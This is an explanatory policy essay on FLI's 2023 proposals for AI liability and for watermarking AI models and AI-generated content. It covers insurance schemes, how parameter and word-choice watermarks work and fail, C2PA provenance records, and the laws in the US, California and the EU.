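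Bankruptcy is a more serious objection, because a company can lose no more than it owns. In the first example, the precaution lowers the chance of an accident causing $1 billion of harm by half a percentage point. A strictly liable developer worth less than $1 billion would therefore save, on average, 0.5% of its worth by taking the precaution. That exceeds the precaution's $2 million cost only if the developer is worth more than $400 million. A start-up worth $100 million would save $500,000 and would skip the precaution. The leading developers are worth far more, but they would be in the start-up's position if the harm ran to trillions, and after human extinction nobody could sue. FLI's 2026 strict liability bill covers only catastrophic harm, where the developer is least likely to be able to pay.

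The law professor Gabriel Weil has suggested that courts award punitive damages, on top of compensation, in smaller cases that could easily have become catastrophes. The company would then pay for the risk it took while it could still afford to. This works only if smaller accidents resembling the catastrophe happen first, and if judges can estimate how close they came to becoming one. The Supreme Court has also indicated that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation.

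Mandatory insurance is a more practical response. If the start-up had to buy $1 billion of cover, a fair premium would be $10 million without the precaution and $5 million with it. Spending $2 million on the precaution would therefore save the start-up $5 million in premiums, provided the insurer could check that it was in place. An insurer can require an inspection before it sells a policy, while a victim sees the evidence only after the harm, if ever. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025) distinguishes deterrence, market-driven governance and quick relief for victims, and recommends blending them. Insurance contributes to all three, because it charges careless companies more and guarantees some money for compensation.

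Insurers may refuse to sell this cover, however. They set prices from past losses, and there is no record of AI catastrophes. They also count on claims arriving separately, whereas one fault in a popular model could harm thousands of customers on the same day. If no insurer will sell the cover, a requirement to buy it amounts to a ban. Supporters can reply that the public already carries the same risk without compensation. That is true, but an insurer may refuse only because it can't estimate the risk, so a refusal doesn't necessarily mean the risk is high.

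American liability rules for nuclear power offer a compromise. Reactor operators must each carry $500 million of private insurance, and after a larger accident they all pay into a shared fund, up to a total of about $16 billion, where their liability ends. Victims of most accidents can count on payment, and each operator has a reason to care about the others' safety. But because of the cap, operators don't pay the full cost of the worst accidents, which with AI are the ones FLI most wants to prevent.

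These liability proposals suit open models poorly. A developer that publishes a model's weights earns nothing from most users but would have to insure against whatever they do with the model. In 2024 FLI proposed a milder rule requiring such developers to take all reasonable measures to stop others from retraining their models for illegal purposes. Its 2026 product liability bill excuses a developer only if someone alters the model "substantially and unforeseeably". People routinely strip the safeguards from open models, so a court could well find the alteration foreseeable and hold the developer responsible. The EU exempts free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which protects hobbyists and universities but not a company that publishes a model to promote its business.

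An American court may have no practical way to collect damages from a foreign developer such as China's DeepSeek. Under the AI LEAD Act, an American business that deployed DeepSeek's model could have to pay instead, so many businesses would probably switch to a developer that could pay its own judgments. That would protect victims, but it would also move customers to the largest American companies.

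## Watermarks for models and for AI-generated content

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) made two recommendations in its April 2023 paper to help trace the source of leaked models and fake recordings, which is necessary before anyone can sue over them. Summaries tend to merge the two into one call for mandatory watermarks. The paper's fifth recommendation was that governments require watermarks in AI models themselves, to help developers act against people who leak or steal them.

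In its seventh recommendation, the Future of Life Institute asked for research funding and provenance standards so that "a reasonable person" could tell whether something online was synthetic or altered. The methods were also meant to protect the creator's privacy. The institute did not propose requiring watermarks on AI-generated text, images or sound.

FLI wanted new laws in this area on disclosure and loyalty. California had required some chatbots to identify themselves since 2019, and almost every country had accepted the principle in a UNESCO agreement. FLI wanted those countries to make the agreement binding. Its strictest proposal was for professionals, such as lawyers and financial advisers, who relied on an AI system. They would have to show "beyond a reasonable doubt", the standard from the March letter, that the system would be as loyal and careful as a human in their position.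 Otherwise they would be held responsible for its breaches.

### The LLaMA leak

FLI's example of a leak was only weeks old. In February 2023 Meta released LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers it approved case by case. Within days someone had posted the files for download on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called it the first public leak of a major technology company's proprietary AI model. Meta did not deny the leak, but it defended its policy of sharing models with researchers and asked at least one website to remove a copy, citing copyright infringement.

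Meta trained its largest LLaMA model, which had 65 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter for each token, the training took about 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP, more than GPT-3 but only a fortieth of the estimate for GPT-4. FLI's proposed pause would therefore have allowed Meta to train the model.

The leak intensified an existing debate over whether outsiders should be able to examine AI models freely or whether openness mostly helps people who want to misuse them (Fortune, 2023). On 6 June, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. In the letter, published by Blumenthal's office, they complained that LLaMA, unlike ChatGPT, would write a message in which a swindler poses as somebody's son and asks for money. They asked how many researchers had received the model, how Meta had vetted them and what it had done to track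 the copies.

The senators were more concerned with whether Meta should have handed out the files at all, and they suspected that it had expected them to spread. They did not ask about watermarks. On 18 July Meta published the model's successor, Llama 2, for anyone to download and for most companies to use for free, which left little reason to look for whoever had leaked the older model.

### Marks inside a model

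FLI wrote that watermarking gives "effective protection" against theft because it makes legal action against leakers possible. But FLI's technical source, *A Systematic Review on Model Watermarking for Neural Networks* (Boenisch, 2020), says that a watermark does not prevent theft, though it can help owners recognize a stolen model and, with some methods, prove that it is theirs.

One way to mark a model is to write a string of bits into its parameters, as *Digital Watermarking for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) proposes. The developer chooses a secret key that combines many parameters into a series of sums, one for each bit. A positive sum stands for 1 and a negative sum for 0. The training program then minimizes

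total loss = ordinary loss + λ × mark loss

where the mark loss is high if the sums have the wrong signs, and λ sets how much the mark counts compared with the model's real task. Large models have more parameters than they need, so the program can usually satisfy both aims. To check a suspicious copy, the owner applies the key and reads off the bits. An unrelated model would match a 64-bit string by chance about once in 18 billion billion attempts.

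Reading those bits requires the model's files, and a thief who runs the model on a private server won't hand them over. Developers can instead train the model to respond oddly to a few secret trigger inputs, then send those inputs to the thief's service. Suppose an image classifier with ten categories has learned random labels for 20 abstract pictures. Another model that guessed among the ten categories would match all 20 labels with a probability of 10⁻²⁰. A language model could learn fixed replies to nonsense phrases in the same way. But Boenisch reviewed only classifiers, so FLI was extending her findings to a kind of model she had not covered.

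Neither kind of mark, in its basic form, would have let Meta identify who put the LLaMA files on 4chan. Everyone already knew that the files were LLaMA. If all copies carry the same mark, the owner can't tell which recipient leaked one. Boenisch calls this a "crucial shortcoming". Each recipient's copy needs its own mark. FLI left out this condition, although its argument about "identifiable leakers" depends on it.

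A ten-bit serial number would be enough to distinguish 1,024 recipients. Meta could have added one to each copy by slightly adjusting the trained model, without retraining it. In practice, Meta would have needed a longer number, because damage to a single bit could otherwise incriminate the wrong researcher. Boenisch compares five methods for marking parameters, none of which gives each copy a unique mark, but she mentions another scheme that uses serial numbers.

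Even a good serial number can only identify whose copy leaked, since a hacker may have stolen the files from an innocent recipient. Two recipients can also compare their copies, find the parameters that differ, and alter them. Someone who breaks into the developer's servers may take a master copy that has no recipient's number.

Watermarks can also disappear by accident. Boenisch lists ten common ways of processing a model that may damage its watermark, including further training, removing redundant parameters, rounding parameter values and using the model's answers to train a smaller one. People do several of these things just to make a large model run on a home computer.

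Unique marks would probably help most by making recipients more careful. That is useful to a company that shares a model with selected partners, but does little for one that keeps its models private or releases them to everyone. A shared mark could still help a company that releases its model to everyone show that a business was using it in breach of the license. FLI wanted the requirement to apply to AI models generally and did not distinguish these cases.

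### A watermark in the choice of words

Text from a chatbot has no parameters to mark, but the software that runs the model can leave a pattern in its choice of words. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, published one such method two months before FLI's letter. Before the program picks each word, it feeds the previous word into a random number generator and uses the result to split the vocabulary into a "green" half and a "red" half. It then favors the green words. The developer can keep the rule for splitting the vocabulary secret. Anyone who knows the rule can reconstruct the lists and count the green words in a text without having access to the model. (Strictly, the lists consist of tokens.)

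The simplest version never uses a red word, which sometimes ruins the text. If "Obama" is red after "Barack", the model has to write something else. Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore preferred to add a constant, δ, to the score of every green word, which multiplies its odds against any red word by e^δ.

With δ = 2, the factor is about 7.4. If the model considers one green and one red word equally likely, the green word's probability rises from 50% to 88%. But if a red word has a probability of 99.9% and all the alternatives are green, its probability falls only to 99.3%. The watermark therefore mainly affects the text where several words are plausible.

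People who don't know the lists will pick green words about half the time. In a text of n words, the expected number of green words is n/2, with a standard deviation of √n/2. For 200 words, that means 100 green words with a standard deviation of 7.07. If a detector finds 140, the result lies

(140 − 100) / 7.07 ≈ 5.7

standard deviations above chance. A person would produce such a text by luck about once in 100 million attempts.

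Kirchenbauer and colleagues set their detection threshold at four standard deviations, which about 3 in 100,000 human texts would exceed by chance. They generated roughly 500 watermarked passages of 200 tokens each with a small language model and detected 98.4% of them. The missed passages were mainly ones where the model had little choice of words, such as text it had memorized.

The threshold matters if someone wants to use a detector's results to punish people. A university that checked 100,000 honestly written essays would expect about three false alarms. If it ran every essay through the detectors of 20 AI companies, each with the same threshold, it would expect about 60.

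Repetitive writing can raise these numbers because a repeated pair of words scores the same every time. A detector can avoid this by counting each pair only once. The calculation also approximates the score's distribution with a bell curve, and *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) introduces tests that use the exact distribution.

Short texts are harder to classify. If 70% of a text's n words are green, as in the example, the number of green words is 0.4√n standard deviations above what chance would produce. A text needs 100 words to reach the threshold of four standard deviations, and a 50-word message reaches only 2.8.

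### How editing weakens the mark

An editor who replaces a word does double damage, because the new word also changes the lists for the word after it. Suppose the editor replaces a random share f of the words without knowing the lists. A word still counts as evidence only if both it and the word before it survive, which has a probability of (1 − f)². The result therefore falls to about

0.4√n × (1 − f)²

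standard deviations. The 200-word text drops below the threshold once the editor has replaced 16% of it, or 32 words. For a text of 1,000 words with the same share of green words, the editor would have to replace 44%. Someone who asks a second model to paraphrase the text changes most of the words in a few seconds.

A developer can help the watermark survive editing by basing the lists on fewer of the preceding words. If the lists depend on none of them, each edit damages the watermark at only one word. But the lists then never change, so the watermark always makes the same words more likely, and an observer with enough text could work out which ones.

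The watermark that Anthropic began to use in 2026 is a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text and does not favor a set of words. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that the method changes only the source of randomness in the model's choices. As a simplified example, suppose a model gives "overcast" a probability of 60% and "grey" 40%. Ordinary software draws a random number between 0 and 1 and writes "overcast" if the number is below 0.6. With the watermark, the software calculates the number from a secret key and the last few words. "Overcast" still comes up about 60% of the time, but someone with the key can check whether a text's words fit the calculated numbers.

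Google DeepMind watermarked some of its chatbot Gemini's answers and found no statistically significant difference in users' ratings, which largely answers the objection that watermarks make writing worse. After Anthropic's announcement, critics still argued that any influence on word choice must lower quality. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026), which FLI publishes, reports a reply from Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the EU's code on marking AI content. She said that quality suffers only in very short texts, and that the drafters had discussed a length threshold with the major developers and set it at 200 tokens, about 150 words.

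Anthropic says that completely rewriting a text removes its watermark, but light editing probably doesn't. The watermark is weaker in factual passages and computer code, where the model has fewer choices about what to write. Anthropic's explanation doesn't include a detection rate. The 98.4% detection rate from 2023 was for a different method and unedited text, so it is at best a rough guide to how well detectors work today.

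A watermark of this kind would not have marked the output of the leaked LLaMA models, because anyone who runs a model on their own computer also controls the software that picks the words and can leave the watermark out.

### Signed records

A provenance record is a note attached to a file, and it leaves the picture or sound unchanged. The main standard is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded in 2021. The software that creates an image computes a hash of it, adds details such as the program and the date, and signs the note with a secret key. A checking tool uses the matching public key to confirm who signed. It then recomputes the hash, which will differ from the original if anyone has changed the image.

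A valid signature is much stronger evidence than a watermark, which gives only a probability, and the record can include a full history of edits. Camera makers can sign real photographs in the same way to support a claim that they are genuine. But the signature proves who signed the file, not that the scene was real, since someone could use a signing camera to photograph a fake image on a screen.

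The record is also easy to lose, because screenshots and many format conversions create a new file without it. Watermarks in the pixels or words stay in the content when people copy it, so developers have good reason to use both methods.

### What Washington did

In the White House's voluntary commitments of July 2023, AI companies agreed to develop watermarks, provenance records or both for AI-generated audio and visual content, along with tools for checking whether their systems had made a given item. This promise did not cover text or marks in the models themselves.

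Google announced its first SynthID watermark, for images, in August 2023. A year later, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had a working text watermark but had not released it. In a company survey, nearly a third of ChatGPT users had said they would use ChatGPT less if it watermarked its text and a rival did not. FLI had complained about this kind of race in its letter, and it is a good argument for a rule that binds all companies at once.

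Blumenthal and Hawley's September 2023 framework would have required AI companies to watermark deepfakes or otherwise disclose them. President Biden required less in section 4.5 of Executive Order 14110, where he gave the Commerce Department 240 days to report on ways to authenticate content, track its provenance, label and detect synthetic material, and prevent AI from producing sexual images of children or of real people without their consent. The department then had 180 days to write guidance. After another 180 days, the White House budget office was to tell federal agencies how to label what they published.

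If every step had taken the full time allowed, agencies would have received their instructions in June 2025, five months after Donald Trump revoked the order. NIST, the standards agency, finished the report in November 2024. The agency surveyed watermarks, signed records and detectors, and found that no single technique was sufficient. Section 4.5 did not require private companies to mark anything.

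The report resembles the research and standards that FLI had asked for, but this is weak evidence that FLI influenced it. The C2PA coalition was already two years old when FLI wrote its paper, and the companies had made their promise three months before Biden's order. Even the *Stochastic Parrots* statement, which rejected FLI's letter, had supported watermarking.

No federal law, order or regulation is known to have required developers to watermark their models. Biden's executive order defined watermarking as embedding information in the outputs of AI, which leaves out marks in a model's parameters. Section 4.2 required companies to report how they protected those parameters, but not to watermark them. By June 2024 the Future of Life Institute had shifted its emphasis. In the summary of its reply to the Senate's AI roadmap, it no longer mentioned model watermarks, but it asked Congress to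 require provenance tracking that is as hard to remove as the science allows.

FLI also endorsed the AI Labeling Act, a bill that would require AI-generated content to carry a clear and permanent notice naming the tool and the date. Congress does not appear to have passed it or any other law that generally requires such content to be marked. The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, but it does not require AI-generated content to be marked.

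### California and the European Union

The rules that now bind American companies come from California and the European Union. California passed its AI Transparency Act in 2024, and it took effect in early August 2026, together with the EU's rules. *California, European Union Enact Laws Requiring Embedded Data on AI-Generated Images* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that the timing was deliberate. State Senator Josh Becker had worked with European lawmakers on the legislation.

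California requires developers to embed hidden information in AI-generated images, video and audio as far as technically feasible. The information must include the company's name, the system's name and version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. Developers must also offer the public a free tool for checking this information. The law does not cover text.

Legislators rewrote much of the act within weeks. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), an amendment enacted on 30 September removed the exemption for systems with up to a million monthly users and dropped the requirement that developers offer users a visible label. The hidden mark must now be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove. A signed record alone would hardly meet that test, since a screenshot doesn't preserve the record, so developers will probably also need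 to watermark the images.

The amendment gives a developer 72 hours to end a license or send a notice once it knows that an identifiable licensee has changed the system so that it no longer complies. The licensee then has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it, for a total of one week. The developer doesn't have to look for violations, and the rule doesn't help against an anonymous person with a leaked copy. To find that person, the developer would first need something like the serial numbers that FLI's proposal implicitly required.

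The EU's AI Act goes further because its marking duty includes text. Since 2 August 2026, the Act has required chatbots to identify themselves as AI, companies to label deepfakes, and AI-generated content to carry machine-readable marks, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

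The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed some of these duties, but most applied from August, according to Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act's Transparency Rules* (2026). The law firm Reed Smith says nobody has to mark content generated before then. Systems already on the market had a transition period that apparently ended on 2 December 2026, when BriefTea's *EU forces AI firms to label synthetic content from today* reported that the marking duty had begun.

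| Measure | Duty to mark AI-generated content | Text covered | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLI's paper, 2023 | None, only research and standards | Yes | Not binding |
| White House commitments, 2023 | A promise by the companies | No | Voluntary |
| Executive Order 14110, section 4.5 | None for companies | Yes, in the study | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California AI Transparency Act | Hidden marks | No | In force |
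| EU AI Act | Machine-readable marks, and visible labels on deepfakes | Yes | In force |

### What the companies do, and what a mark tells a reader

Google has watermarked Gemini's text since 2024, according to Every's *How Claude’s Text Watermarks Work*, and around 190 organizations, including Anthropic, have signed the EU's code on marking AI-generated content. Anthropic marks text worldwide because it has no lasting way to limit the watermark to Europe, so American readers can receive watermarked text even though no American law requires the watermark.

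Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists text watermarks for all the company's current models and several older ones. On six of the older models, the watermark may be unreliable if a customer changes certain settings, such as how randomly the model chooses words. Anyone can check a file for a signed record from Anthropic, but the text detector is open only to approved organizations, such as regulators, fact-checkers and universities, and to some business customers. Opening it to everyone would let a cheating student edit an essay until the detector no longer found a watermark.

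A watermark can mislead people about who wrote a text. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press officers who use Claude to tidy up or translate their own press releases could end up with an AI signature on them. Anthropic replies that simple proofreading leaves too few of the model's words to detect, but it confirms that translations carry the watermark because the model chooses every word. Its detector can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited.

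The absence of a mark is even less informative. Suppose half of the texts a reader sees come from AI, and detectors can find a mark in 60% of those. Ignoring false alarms, the probability that an unmarked text came from AI is

(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5) ≈ 29%.

A reader who finds no watermark has learned something, but not enough to trust the text. A propagandist who runs an open model without a watermark will always produce unmarked text, and may benefit if readers come to assume that unmarked material is human-made. FLI had hoped that an ordinary person could tell whether content was synthetic or natural. Current watermarks can often confirm that a cooperating company's system was involved, which helps against careless fakers but does little to stop determined ones.

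Ordinary readers will also see few of these marks unless social networks display them. Walter Pasquarelli, a researcher at Cambridge whom Uuk cites, thinks AI developers will have to work with the platforms to make this happen. He also points to evidence that people engage much less with material once they know AI made it. Platforms that earn money from engagement therefore have a reason not to display the marks.
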